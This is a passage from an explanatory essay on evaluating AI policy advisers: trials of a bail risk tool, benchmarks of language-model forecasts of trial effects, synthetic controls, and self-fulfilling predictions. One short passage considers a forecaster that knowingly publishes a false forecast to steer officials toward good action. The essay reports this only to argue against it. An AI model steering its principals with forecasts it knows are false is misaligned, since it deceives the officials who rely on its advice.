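Good overlap doesn't remove confounding. Suppose an earlier minister offered coaching in 20 of the 100 type B districts, and 50% of jobseekers in those districts were in work, compared with 40% in the other 80. She may have chosen districts where she knew a new factory would open, in which case the factories could explain some of the ten-point difference. If the factories aren't in the records, the estimated probabilities and the predictions will both be wrong, and double robustness gives no protection.

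Sensitivity analysis asks how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Let δ be the largest difference, in points, between the two groups of districts if both had received the same treatment. With coaching, the 80 would have recorded between 50 − δ and 50 + δ. Without it, the 20 would have recorded between 40 − δ and 40 + δ. Averaging over all 100 districts, the effect of coaching lies between

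10 − δ and 10 + δ.

The evaluators can conclude that coaching helped as long as δ is below 10. They can't measure δ, but they can compare it with the effect of adjusting for a known factor. If adjusting for last year's employment, which the minister certainly looked at, changes the estimate by three points, a hidden cause would need to matter more than three times as much to cancel the effect. Some would find that reassuring, but an official who remembers the factories might still think such a cause is plausible.

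Statisticians often put the limit elsewhere, for example on how far a hidden cause could change the odds that a district gets coaching. Guerdan and colleagues show that several of these assumptions give upper and lower bounds on the missing outcomes for each kind of case. Whichever assumption the evaluators use, they should publish the limit at which the conclusion fails, so that readers can judge whether the assumption is plausible.

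Past records can sometimes show what another policy would have done, because some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Judges differ in how many defendants they release, and Kleinberg and colleagues used these differences to study bail. A lenient judge's records include outcomes for people whom a strict judge would have detained. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, the judges' defendants are comparable, and the extra releases show what happens when courts detain fewer people. A ministry could look for similar differences between regional officials who apply the same rules more or less generously, though officials rarely get their regions at random.

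### A trial that randomises the advice

Evaluators can also randomise whether officials see the advice and leave the decisions to them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to demand cash bail from people who have been arrested or release them without a deposit. A risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the chances of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge received the recommendation in a random half of cases.

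In the trial, a good decision is one that requires cash bail from someone who would commit a new crime if released, or releases someone who would not. Because of selective labels, the record shows the mistaken releases but not the unnecessary demands for bail.

Randomisation avoids this problem because both halves should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released. In a made-up example, each half has 1,000 cases and includes N such people.

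| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Released, no new crime | 550 | 540 |
| Unnecessary bail | N − 550 | N − 540 |

Nobody knows N, or how many people in either half faced unnecessary demands for bail. But the difference between the halves is 10, whatever N is. In this version the tool prevents 10 mistaken releases and causes 10 unnecessary demands for bail, so the total number of mistakes stays the same.

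In 1,891 real cases, the recommendations made no statistically significant difference to the judge's overall error rate or to either kind of error separately. Without seeing the tool's recommendation, the judge disagreed with it in slightly more than 30% of cases, and seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. As in the Swiss employment offices, the advice changed few decisions, so it couldn't change many outcomes. Even the best rule the evaluators found for when to show the recommendation lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

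They also estimated how the tool would have done on its own, although no part of the trial let it decide. They could only put bounds on its performance, because they don't know how people would have behaved if released in cases where the tool recommended release but the judge demanded bail. The bounds were still informative because the tool was usually harsher than the judge, and when it recommends bail but the judge releases the person, the outcome is on record. On its own, the tool would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The judge's decisions were clearly preferable if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that ratio, they couldn't tell which was better. Llama 3, a language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judge, but it is much weaker than the models of 2026.

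Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration of the method, because the data cover only about 40% of the trial's cases. They also define a good decision only by what a person would do if released, not by whether bail would have prevented the crime.

### When the adviser has changed since the trial

By the time a year-long trial ends, the developers will probably have replaced the adviser with a new version. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) works out what the old trial can show about the new version. Where the new version makes the same recommendation as a version in the trial, evaluators can reuse the trial's outcomes, weighted using the probability that a case was assigned a version that agrees with the new one. Where it recommends something that no version in the trial recommended for that kind of case, the trial data don't limit what the outcome could be.

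There is a complication even where the versions agree, because people may respond differently to the same recommendation if they trust its source more. Chen and Oberst assume that a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome when the recommendation is the same. The old results then give a minimum for a better model. If the ministry's new version performs better and agrees with the old one in 90% of districts, and those districts averaged 51% in work during the trial, the new version should achieve at least

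0.9 × 51 + 0.1 × 0 = 45.9%.

If the ministry assumes that no district would fall below 30%, the minimum rises to 48.9%. Both minimums put an upper bound on the harm the update could do, but neither shows that it is an improvement.

Evaluators can partly test the assumption about trust if the trial included two models of different quality. If the better model had worse outcomes in the cases where the two models agreed, the assumption is false. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several models in a trial. Using models that disagree with each other also produces outcomes for more kinds of recommendation, so a future version is less likely to recommend something untried.

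They also warn against approving an update just because it predicts better. In their simulation of a hospital alarm, a model that predicts disease correctly in 62.5% of cases leads to 48% survival, while one that is correct in only 47.5% of cases leads to 71%. The more accurate model raises many alarms for obviously ill patients, whom doctors are already watching, while the other alerts doctors to patients they would have missed. The numbers are invented, but an employment adviser could easily go wrong in the same way by becoming very good at forecasting outcomes in districts where coaching makes little difference.

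### Policies that cover the whole country

Some policies can't vary between regions for long. If a government wants a wage subsidy everywhere, it may still be able to introduce it in stages, with a lottery to decide which regions go first. The regions still waiting show what would have happened without it. If employment rises from 48% to 52% in the first group and from 49% to 50% in the regions still waiting, the estimated effect is 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points. This is easier to defend than a permanent lottery because every region gets the subsidy in the end. But once they all have it, there is no comparison group, so the method can't measure effects that take longer to appear than the last region waits.

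Evaluators also have to be careful when using the first regions as a comparison for later ones. If the subsidy adds three points immediately and two more in its second year, comparing the second group's gain with the first group's gain that year would give 3 − 2 = 1 point, a third of the immediate effect.

If the subsidy has to start everywhere in a country on the same day, evaluators can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other countries. They choose non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the average match the country's own figures from before the policy as closely as possible. Here the country introduces its subsidy at the start of year 4, and three neighbours never do. The figures are the percentage of jobseekers in work after a year.

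| Year | Country | Neighbour P | Neighbour Q | Neighbour R | 0.4 × P + 0.6 × Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 56 | 46 | 62 | 50 |
| 2 | 52 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 52 |
| 3 | 51 | 57 | 47 | 63 | 51 |
| 4 | 51 | 54 | 44 | 61 | 48 |

With weights of 0.4 on P, 0.6 on Q and none on R, the average matches the country exactly for three years. In year 4 it falls to 48% while the country stays at 51%, so the estimated effect of the subsidy is three points. A comparison with the year before would have shown no effect, because a downturn cancelled the gain. If an adviser had forecast 51% both with and without the subsidy, its forecast for the adopted policy would have been perfect, and only the synthetic control would have shown that it had missed the effect.

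This estimate is weak evidence by itself. With three neighbours to weight and only three years to match, a perfect fit could be a coincidence. One of the neighbours might also have cut its own employment programme in year 4, or lost jobs to the country with the subsidy, and either would exaggerate the effect. Evaluators can check for chance by repeating the calculation for each neighbour as if it had introduced the subsidy, to see how large a gap appears without the policy. But with four countries, the real gap would be the largest one time in four by luck alone, so evaluators would need many more countries to rule out chance.

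## Testing the adviser's forecasts against experiments

The ministry can learn what coaching does in type B districts by holding a lottery and waiting a year, but it can't do this for every policy it considers. Other researchers regularly run randomised trials that measure policy effects. If the adviser forecasts those effects before the results appear, evaluators can grade its forecasts directly against the measured effects, whichever policies the ministry adopted.

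### Forecasting trials from their plans

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) graded six language models in this way. Economists often register a trial before running it, in a public entry that describes the treatment, participants and outcomes. Some also publish a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the statistical methods before the results are known. Vivalt searched two registries and found 39 suitable papers whose results first became public in 2026. All but two used randomisation.

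Claude Opus 5 turned the registrations and plans into numerical questions, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. Neither had the results. One question was how many percentage points a set of pricing schemes would add to the chance that a shop visitor buys something. The models then gave a mean forecast and an 80% interval for each question, without web access.

To guard against leakage, Vivalt scored each model only on results released after that model's cut-off date. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Astra's cut-off was 30 April 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. No model reported remembering a result from the papers in the sample, although models remembered some results from papers that Vivalt excluded because of earlier disclosures.

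Trials measure different outcomes, such as test scores and votes, so Vivalt divided each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. For a yes-or-no outcome that is true of a share p of people, the SD is √(p(1 − p)). If 40% of jobseekers are in work, the SD is 0.49, or 49 percentage points, so raising the share by ten percentage points is an effect of about 0.2 SD.

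Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 SD, or about 2.6 points of employment on this scale. Its mean absolute error was nearly twice as large, at 0.098 SD, because its forecasts for a few papers were far off. By comparison, the employment adviser's forecasts of the effect of coaching were off by ten points in both types of district.

The table gives mean squared errors for results released from May onwards.

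| Forecast | Each paper counts equally | Each question counts equally | Sampling error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.038 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.032 |

Astra's error was 47% lower than if it had always predicted zero, and 39% lower than if it had always predicted the average effect in the other papers. When each question counts equally, its error was about 36% lower than either baseline's. Both baselines are weak, though, because neither uses any information about the treatment.

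A stronger baseline would use earlier trials of the same programme. Vivalt tried this with an older collection of trials, predicting each result from the others on the same programme and outcome. The mean squared error was 0.095, but the effects in that collection were larger than in the new sample. After Vivalt rescaled them to match, the error was 0.035, and Astra's advantage was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.116). A ministry with many past trials on coaching may therefore gain less from the adviser than the headline comparison suggests.

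The models' 80% intervals were fairly reliable. For five of the six models, they contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. Those of GPT-5.1, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, contained 65.3%. Errors also tended to be larger when the intervals were wider, so a ministry could use the width to decide which policies most need their own trial.

### Allowing for the trial's own error

A trial's result also contains chance, because a different draw of participants would have given a slightly different answer. Let f be the forecast, t the true effect and r the effect that the trial reports. If r is right on average and has a standard error of SE, the expected value of (f − r)² is

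(f − t)² + SE².

A forecaster who knew the true effect exactly would therefore still have an expected squared error of SE². In a trial comparing 200 coached jobseekers with 200 others, the standard error is about 0.1 SD, so SE² is about 0.01, almost half of Astra's mean squared error.

Vivalt removes this part by subtraction:

adjusted error = the sum of w × [(f − r)² − SE²],

where the weights w add up to 1 and give each paper the same total weight. The calculation needs a standard error for every result, which was available for 538 of Astra's questions, from 19 papers. On these questions, Astra's error fell from 0.024 to 0.015, so chance in the trials accounted for nearly two-fifths of it. The correction takes the same amount off every forecaster's error, which increases the relative lead of the better one. Astra's error was 50% lower than that of always predicting zero before the correction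 and 62% lower after it.

Subtracting SE² from the squared error is valid only if the forecast is unrelated to the trial's sampling error. A model that had seen the reported result could copy it exactly, and its adjusted error would be −SE², lower than the zero expected from a perfect forecast of the true effect. The correction therefore makes this kind of leakage more damaging.

Even an error of this size might be too large for the ministry's decision. Astra's adjusted error before rounding is 0.0145, and its square root is 0.12 SD, or about six points of employment. If the forecasts for the two types of district had unrelated errors of that size, the typical error in the difference between them would be about eight points. The true difference in the example is also eight points (ten in type B, two in type A), so the adviser could easily recommend the wrong type. The errors would probably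 partly cancel because both forecasts are about the same programme, but evaluators should check this by separately scoring forecasts of the difference between groups.

### From 14,103 questions to 1,459

About nine in ten of the original questions never reached the main analysis.

| Stage | Questions | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the registrations and plans | 14,103 | 39 |
| Matched to a result in the paper | 5,307 | 39 |
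| Convertible to standard deviations | 3,171 | 39 |
| About a treatment effect | 3,068 | 39 |
| Close match to the result, and not about a continuous moderator | 1,459 | 36 |

The first step removed the most questions, mostly because the paper contained no single number that answered them. Much of this loss may be harmless, because a model can write questions about every combination of treatment, subgroup and date in a plan, including many that the researchers never meant to report. But researchers may also leave out outcomes on which the treatment had no effect. A forecast of "always zero" would have done well on those, so their absence could exaggerate the models' lead.

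The last step removed more than half of the remaining questions, mostly because the paper's result answered a somewhat different question. Removing them makes the scores more meaningful, and Vivalt kept the forecasts out of the screening, so questions can't have been deliberately kept because the models got them right. The questions that were kept may still be easier than those removed, since a trial that changed after registration is harder both to match and to forecast.

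Three papers supply 611 of Astra's 862 questions: a trial of newspaper subscriptions in Brazil (319), an experiment on admissions to nursing homes (275) and a trial of AI conversations as a remedy for loneliness (17). The plans for all three reported pilot findings. The nursing-home plan gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in how homes had responded, which nearly reveals the answer. Counting each paper equally reduces the influence of these three, and Vivalt also tried leaving them out. On the remaining 251 questions, Astra's mean squared error was 0.023, against 0.038 for the average of the other papers, so pilot findings don't explain its lead.

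Vivalt also chose registrations with detailed descriptions, and the models tended to do better when the description was longer. A minister's question is usually much vaguer than a trial plan. If an official asks about "more support for jobseekers" without saying who gets what and for how long, the adviser's accuracy on trials is a poor guide to how accurate its answer will be.

Two of the 36 papers report trials of help for jobseekers, and together they supplied 235 questions. Their results came out before May, so only the older models forecast them. Astra's headline score therefore includes no trial of the kind of programme the employment ministry runs.

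### Simulating people with and without the policy

The ministry could have a language model play thousands of jobseekers, some with coaching and some without, and subtract one group's average from the other's, instead of asking the model for the effect directly. It could then check the simulated answers against a survey of real jobseekers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether a simulation that passes such a check also gets the effects right.

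Li and Ji used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each participant saw one of 11 climate messages or exercises, or none, and then reported their beliefs and their support for climate policies. Participants could also do a task that planted up to eight trees. Three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predicted each person's answers from a profile that included age, country, education and politics, and from the text of any message the person had seen. Li and Ji put every outcome on a scale from 0 to 100.

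The models' simulated answers differed from the real ones by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average. By this measure, the models were nearly as accurate as two simple regressions, which were off by 23.0 and 23.7 points. The models' errors in predicting average effects were 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4.

That last comparison is not a fair test of forecasting, because the regressions were fitted to data from people who had already seen each message, while the models had to predict its effect. Comparisons among the simulations are stronger evidence. Across countries, the correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the effects was only 0.10. Li and Ji also chose a prompt as a ministry without trial data would have to, by testing which one best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message. The chosen prompt included real answers from six similar people,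 but it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku on tree planting, that error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

As with the adviser's own forecasts, errors cancel out if they are the same with and without the policy, but checking the answers doesn't show whether they are the same. A simulation that was almost perfect about individuals could still be wrong by three points in the coached group only, and that error might be as large as the whole effect.

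Part of the problem was that the simulated people's behaviour matched their beliefs too closely. Among real participants, the correlation between climate beliefs and tree planting was 0.11, but in one model's simulations it was 0.39. A message that changed a simulated person's mind would therefore tend to change their behaviour too. A simulated jobseeker might read about coaching, report feeling more motivated and find a job, even if motivation has little effect on whether real jobseekers find work.

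Li and Ji tested small, older models on a single subject, and cite earlier work in which simulations got the direction of effects right but exaggerated their size. Larger models may do better, but the ministry would need trial results to know that, even if its simulated jobseekers were realistic.

### Past policies with surprising results

An adviser might forecast ordinary trials well and still fail when a policy does the opposite of what people expect. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four language models on 40 published policy evaluations, using five styles of prompt and ten repetitions of each, for 8,000 answers. In one case, daycare centres in Israel began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased.

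The models were right 79.6% of the time, but this average is misleading. In 14 cases, they only had to say yes or no to a stated hypothesis, and they scored 98.7%. The correct answer was "no" in all 14, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The models scored 69.3% in the other 26 cases, where they had to say whether an outcome would have risen, fallen or stayed about the same without the policy.

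On these harder questions, the models were right about 69% of the time when the finding was surprising and 68.2% of the time when a well-informed layperson would expect it, so surprising findings were no harder on average. Telling the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 points on the expected findings but only 13.8 on the surprising ones. The paper calls intuitiveness the dominant factor, but the statistic it cites for this measures how much difficulty varied between cases for any reason.

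GPT-5.2 was right on 94.5% of the harder questions with surprising answers, while GPT-4.1 was right on 43.2%. Neither figure measures forecasting, because the benchmark deliberately uses studies famous enough to be in the training data. Some errors may come from the wording of the questions. They asked what would have happened without the policy, and a model that overlooked "without" would give the opposite of the right answer. When the correct answer was a rise, 72% of the wrong answers were a fall.

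The most worrying result for a ministry is that accuracy on the harder questions fell from 72% with a plain question to 34.2% when the prompt mentioned that some analysts thought the policy had made no difference. An official who mentions the department's own view when asking for a forecast could easily get that view back.

These studies don't really conflict with Vivalt's, because they test different abilities and mostly weaker models. Vivalt asked strong models directly for the average effect in a new trial, while Li and Ji had weak models play individual people, and the 40 cases tested only whether models could predict the direction of old results. Still, a low average error could hide failures on surprising policies if most trials turn out roughly as expected. Evaluators could check this by asking officials to forecast the same trials, then scoring the adviser separately on those the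 officials got badly wrong, where the ministry would gain most from good advice.

### Worlds that can run twice

A trial gives an average effect over many people, but ForecastBench-Sim, the benchmark built on a strategy game, can show what happens in a single case with and without an intervention by running two copies of the same game. Lee and colleagues distinguish three kinds of forecast that the benchmark can score: what will happen, what tends to happen in games where some event occurs, and what would happen if someone made that event occur, which is the kind a ministry needs.

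In one pilot, Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic. In the other, they added 500 gold to its treasury. Nine models forecast how the game would go, first without knowing about the change and then knowing about it. The researchers scored both forecasts against the altered game and called the improvement the intervention gain. Every model's average gain was positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

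To check whether the models were reacting to the word "if" rather than to the change itself, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, almost the same as the 0.169 it got with no condition. With the republic, the score rose to 0.360, so the content of the condition clearly mattered. But 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The positive gains suggest that knowing about the republic may have improved the forecasts, but they were still poor.

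Chance is a problem here too, because two copies of a game can diverge through random events unrelated to the change. Lee and colleagues propose running each starting position many times, which would average out much of this randomness and give forecasters a target close to a true probability.

Some forecasting skill seems to carry over from the game to real events. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between scores in the game and scores on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions was 0.43, and it was 0.63 for the shortest forecasts in the game. But these figures are for ordinary forecasts, and there is no similar evidence for forecasts of what a change would do. A game also has fixed rules, and a language model may have read the manual that explains what a republic does, whereas a labour market has no manual. The ministry could reasonably use a simulated world to reject an adviser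 that can't reason about a simple change, but success there would be weak evidence about the adviser's forecasts for coaching.

### From trials to policies that nobody has tried

The trials in Vivalt's sample test interventions such as AI tutoring, incentives to take HIV medication, rewards for using less electricity at peak times and help with property tax appeals. Nearly all are small enough to run on some people and not others, easy to stop and acceptable to an ethics board. Ministers also have to decide whether to raise income tax, reform pensions or go to war. Good forecasts of trials are some evidence that an adviser understands how people respond to policies, but there are several reasons to doubt that its accuracy would carry over to decisions like these.

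The effects in the trials were small. Always predicting zero gave a mean squared error of 0.040, which is the average squared effect, so a typical effect was about 0.2 SD. An adviser that leans towards small effects would do well on such trials but could badly underestimate the effect of a major reform.

The sample also includes few trials that found harm, because researchers rarely test treatments they expect to do harm. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the adviser would warn a minister against a very harmful policy.

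A policy's effect can also depend on its scale. Consider a trial that coaches 100 randomly chosen jobseekers in a district with 1,000, where 40% would otherwise find work. Coaching gets 50 of the 100 into work instead of 40, but six of those ten extra jobs would have gone to other jobseekers in the district. The share in work among the other 900 therefore falls from 40% to 39.3%, and comparing the two groups gives an effect of 10.7 points, although only four more people in the district are in work. If the ministry coached everybody and each 100 places still added only four jobs, employment would rise by four points. An adviser that forecast the trial perfectly and predicted the same effect for the national programme would be more than six points too high. Choosing whole districts by lottery avoids most of this problem, but not if jobseekers take jobs from people in the next district.

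Two studies in the sample, one on school phone bans and the other on restrictions on buying sugary drinks with American food assistance, are closer to what ministers decide. Neither was randomised. Only the drinks study came out late enough to be used to test Astra, and it supplied 14 of the 862 questions.

Vivalt argues that forecasts are useful if they improve on the judgement officials would otherwise rely on, even if they aren't as good as a trial, because often there is no trial. This argument is good when applied to small programmes, where a ministry can compare the adviser's record with its officials' on the same trials. Neither has such a record for a war or a new tax system, so the trials can't establish that the adviser is the better guide there, although it might be.

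Evaluators can partly test whether the adviser's accuracy carries over from trials to untried reforms. They could ask experts to sort planned trials by how closely they resemble earlier ones, then check whether the adviser's forecasts are less accurate for the unfamiliar ones. If its 80% intervals contained 80% of results for familiar treatments but only 50% for new ones, the ministry should distrust its intervals for an untried reform. If they contained about 80% for both, that would be encouraging, though even the least familiar trial differs greatly from a national pension reform.

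### When the true effect is also an estimate

If nobody can randomise a policy, evaluators may grade the adviser against a statistical estimate of the policy's effect. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform whose users can attach corrections to misleading posts. It covered five changes to the rules for these corrections between 2023 and 2025, such as paying people for approved ones. Language models received each new policy and data from before it, then predicted whether four measures of activity would rise, fall or stay stable over two periods, for a total of 40 questions.

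Fan and colleagues determined the right answers by fitting a regression to data from before each change, accounting for the trend and for differences between days of the week, and projecting what would have happened without the change. If actual activity was within 20% of the projection, the answer was "stable". GPT-6 Astra got 66.7% right, while 12 human forecasters averaged 50.0%. All five changes came before Astra's training cut-off, so its training data may have included the outcomes. With so few events, one or two could also account for the gap between Astra and the human forecasters.

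The answers also depend on the regression. If users submitted 100 corrections a day before a change and 125 after it, the answer is "rise" if the regression projected 100 for the period after it and "stable" if it projected 130. Fan and colleagues say they do not attribute the differences to the policies, but a ministry that used the same method to grade its adviser on policy effects would be doing so.

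The adviser's forecast and the evaluators' estimate can contain the same error. In type A districts, the adviser forecast 50% in work without coaching, when the true figure was 60%. Suppose employment there had been falling for a few years, and both the adviser and the evaluators' regression extrapolated that decline. The regression would also project 50% without coaching. After seeing 62% in work with coaching, the evaluators would estimate the effect at 12 points, exactly as the adviser had forecast, and give the forecast a perfect score even though the true effect is two points.

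If the adviser's error is u + v and the yardstick's error is u + w, the evaluators see a difference of v − w. The shared error, u, cancels however large it is. More cases don't help unless the shared error varies between them and averages out. A synthetic control has the same weakness if it relies on the same misleading comparison as the adviser.

Published findings can also be an unreliable standard for judging forecasts. In the benchmark of 40 past policies, the models did worst on American laws that give people the right to carry concealed guns, answering only 38% of questions correctly. The answer key is based on the finding that these laws increase violent crime, but researchers still dispute this, as He acknowledges, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of the evidence.

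Evaluators can reduce the risk by grading the adviser with several methods that make different assumptions and reporting each grade. They can also test a method in places where researchers have already used a lottery to measure the effect. If the regression gives 12 points for type A where the lottery gave two, evaluators should not use the regression to grade the adviser elsewhere.

It is also risky to let the adviser, or another copy of the same language model, design the evaluation. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *InterveneBench*, asked language models to design evaluations of policies from 744 published studies. The best, GPT-5.1, was only 49.3% accurate in choosing the statistical model. Newer systems may well choose better, but an evaluation that shares the adviser's assumptions can still hide its errors.

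## When the advice changes the outcome it predicts

The language models in Vivalt's study forecast the results of trials that had already ended, so the forecasts could not affect those results. A ministry wants forecasts so that it can act on them, and its actions change what happens. A forecast that changes the outcome it predicts is called a performative forecast. The change can make the forecast wrong or make it right, and the second case is harder to notice.

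### Warnings that prove false because they work

Suppose an adviser forecasts a large wave of infections. The government limits gatherings, and the wave never comes. An evaluator who compares the forecast with the outcome will mark the forecast wrong, even if acting on it saved many lives.

A more skilful forecaster would not necessarily avoid this. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from Covid-19, in which a forecaster publishes a single probability that infections will be high, and the government imposes social distancing only if that probability is above 50%. Infections are always low with distancing and always high without it. A forecast of 80% therefore leads the government to act, which makes the true probability zero, while a forecast of 20% leads it to do nothing, which makes the true probability 100%. Every other forecast is wrong for the same reason, even if the forecaster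 knows exactly how the disease spreads and how the government will react.

The problem disappears if the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each policy, 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The government then chooses distancing, and infections stay low, as forecast.

A single correct forecast can exist if the government reacts gradually. If it tightens the rules in proportion to the forecast, so that a forecast of F leaves a true probability of 1 − F, only a forecast of 50% is correct. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue against aiming for such forecasts. In this example, the correct forecast would leave the public with a 50% chance of a wave that a forecast of 100% would have prevented.

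The forecaster could instead publish a forecast of 100% because it would have good effects, while knowing that it will prove false. Zezulka and Genin expect officials to notice eventually that they are being steered and stop trusting the forecasts. If the forecaster publishes a separate forecast for each policy, it can be honest and still give the government a reason to act.

### When a forecast for each policy is enough

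This solution works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy. If A is the policy and Y is the outcome, the condition is

P(Y | A, forecast) = P(Y | A),

which means that once the policy is fixed, a different forecast would make no difference. Hidden causes that influence both the policy and the outcome can break the condition too. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things can influence which, this condition is what guarantees that a correct forecast exists. Without it there may still be one, but that depends on the particular numbers. They acknowledge that the condition may be hard to justify in practice.

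People who read that infections will soar without distancing rules may stay at home before the government decides anything, and infections without the rules will then be lower than forecast. If the ministry announces that type B districts will do badly without coaching, employers may avoid those districts. Zezulka and Genin think such effects are usually small when a caseworker sees the forecast privately and someone else runs the training. The effects are more likely when a ministry publishes its forecasts for whole districts.

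Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who avoided the problem by looking only a short time ahead, so that new restrictions would barely affect the result. That approach wouldn't help with a coaching programme that takes a year.

The ministry could test whether its forecasts have effects of their own. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and checking whether the outcomes differ. Giving officials random forecasts would mislead them, but the ministry could adapt the idea by giving a group of jobseekers the same coaching and telling a random half of them the forecast. If shares a and b of the two halves find work, the estimated minimum number of people in each half is

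N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

using a standard test at the 5% level. If hearing the forecast raises the share in work from 50% to 60%, N is about 190. If it raises the share only to 52%, N is about 4,800. Even these numbers are optimistic. With N people in each half, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. The ministry would need roughly twice as many people to detect it four times in five.

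The method also assumes that the forecast affects everyone in much the same way. If it encourages some jobseekers and discourages just as many others, the average may not change, and the test would then miss both effects.

### Predictions that come true by doing harm

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. It then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the better prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy helped most.

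The table uses invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group.

| Tumour | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 (treated) |
| Fast-growing | 50 | 30 (not treated) |

A model's accuracy can appear to improve when its advice leads to more deaths. Hospitals often judge such models by their discrimination, which is how well they separate people who will have an outcome from people who won't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

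With only two groups, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC is

½ × (share of survivors who were in the better group) + ½ × (share of deaths that were in the worse group).

When everyone was treated, this was ½ × 60/110 + ½ × 50/90 = 0.55. When treatment follows the model, it is ½ × 60/90 + ½ × 70/110 = 0.65. The two groups are now easier to tell apart because more of the patients with the worse prognosis die. The Brier score would not reveal the harm either. If the model's forecasts are 60% and 50%, the score is 0.245 both before and after, because a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

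Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of prognosis and treatment effect. Some models caused harm while their AUC rose, even when treatment effects were not extreme. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

Even when a self-fulfilling prediction does no harm, it can stop people from learning whether it was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which the prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction was right, but the death doesn't show that. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model might exclude patients who have had a stem-cell transplant because it predicts that fewer than 10% will survive. If ECMO later improves enough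 to save many of these patients, nobody will notice, because none of them will receive it.

Employment services could easily make this mistake. Zezulka and Genin discuss a case based on an Austrian system that predicts long-term unemployment. Some officials might want to reserve good courses for people at moderate risk because they believe those at high risk won't find work anyway. Zezulka and Genin found in Swiss records that high-risk jobseekers had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most from them. Denying them those programmes would make the predictions more likely to come true.

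### What a change in AUC can mean

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC indicates harm. They assume that the model divides people into two groups, the earlier policy treated everyone or no one, and the mix of people stays the same. The new policy treats only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome.

| Predicted outcome | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
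|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good, such as survival | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Under these assumptions, the new policy changes the treatment of only one group. A rising AUC means the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart, so either the group with better prospects has improved or the other has got worse. We can tell which from the earlier policy. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital used to treat everyone, so only the patients with the worse prognosis lost treatment. The rise in AUC must therefore be due to their deaths.

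This reasoning doesn't apply to every policy change. Suppose coaching raises employment by ten points in type A districts and two points in type B, and the ministry moves it from type A to type B. Employment would fall from 70% to 60% in type A and rise from 40% to 42% in type B. The AUC would fall because the two rates are closer together, as it would after a successful new programme for the districts at greatest risk. But average employment would drop by four points. When there are many kinds of district, or the earlier policy already varied between them, evaluators can't tell from the AUC alone whether a change helped or harmed. An outside event such as a factory closure could also change the AUC.

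Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for harm when somebody has already introduced a model without a proper trial. They do not recommend it for evaluating new models, for which they prefer trials that randomise which caregivers see the predictions, as the Swiss pilot did with caseworkers.

### Calibrated before and after

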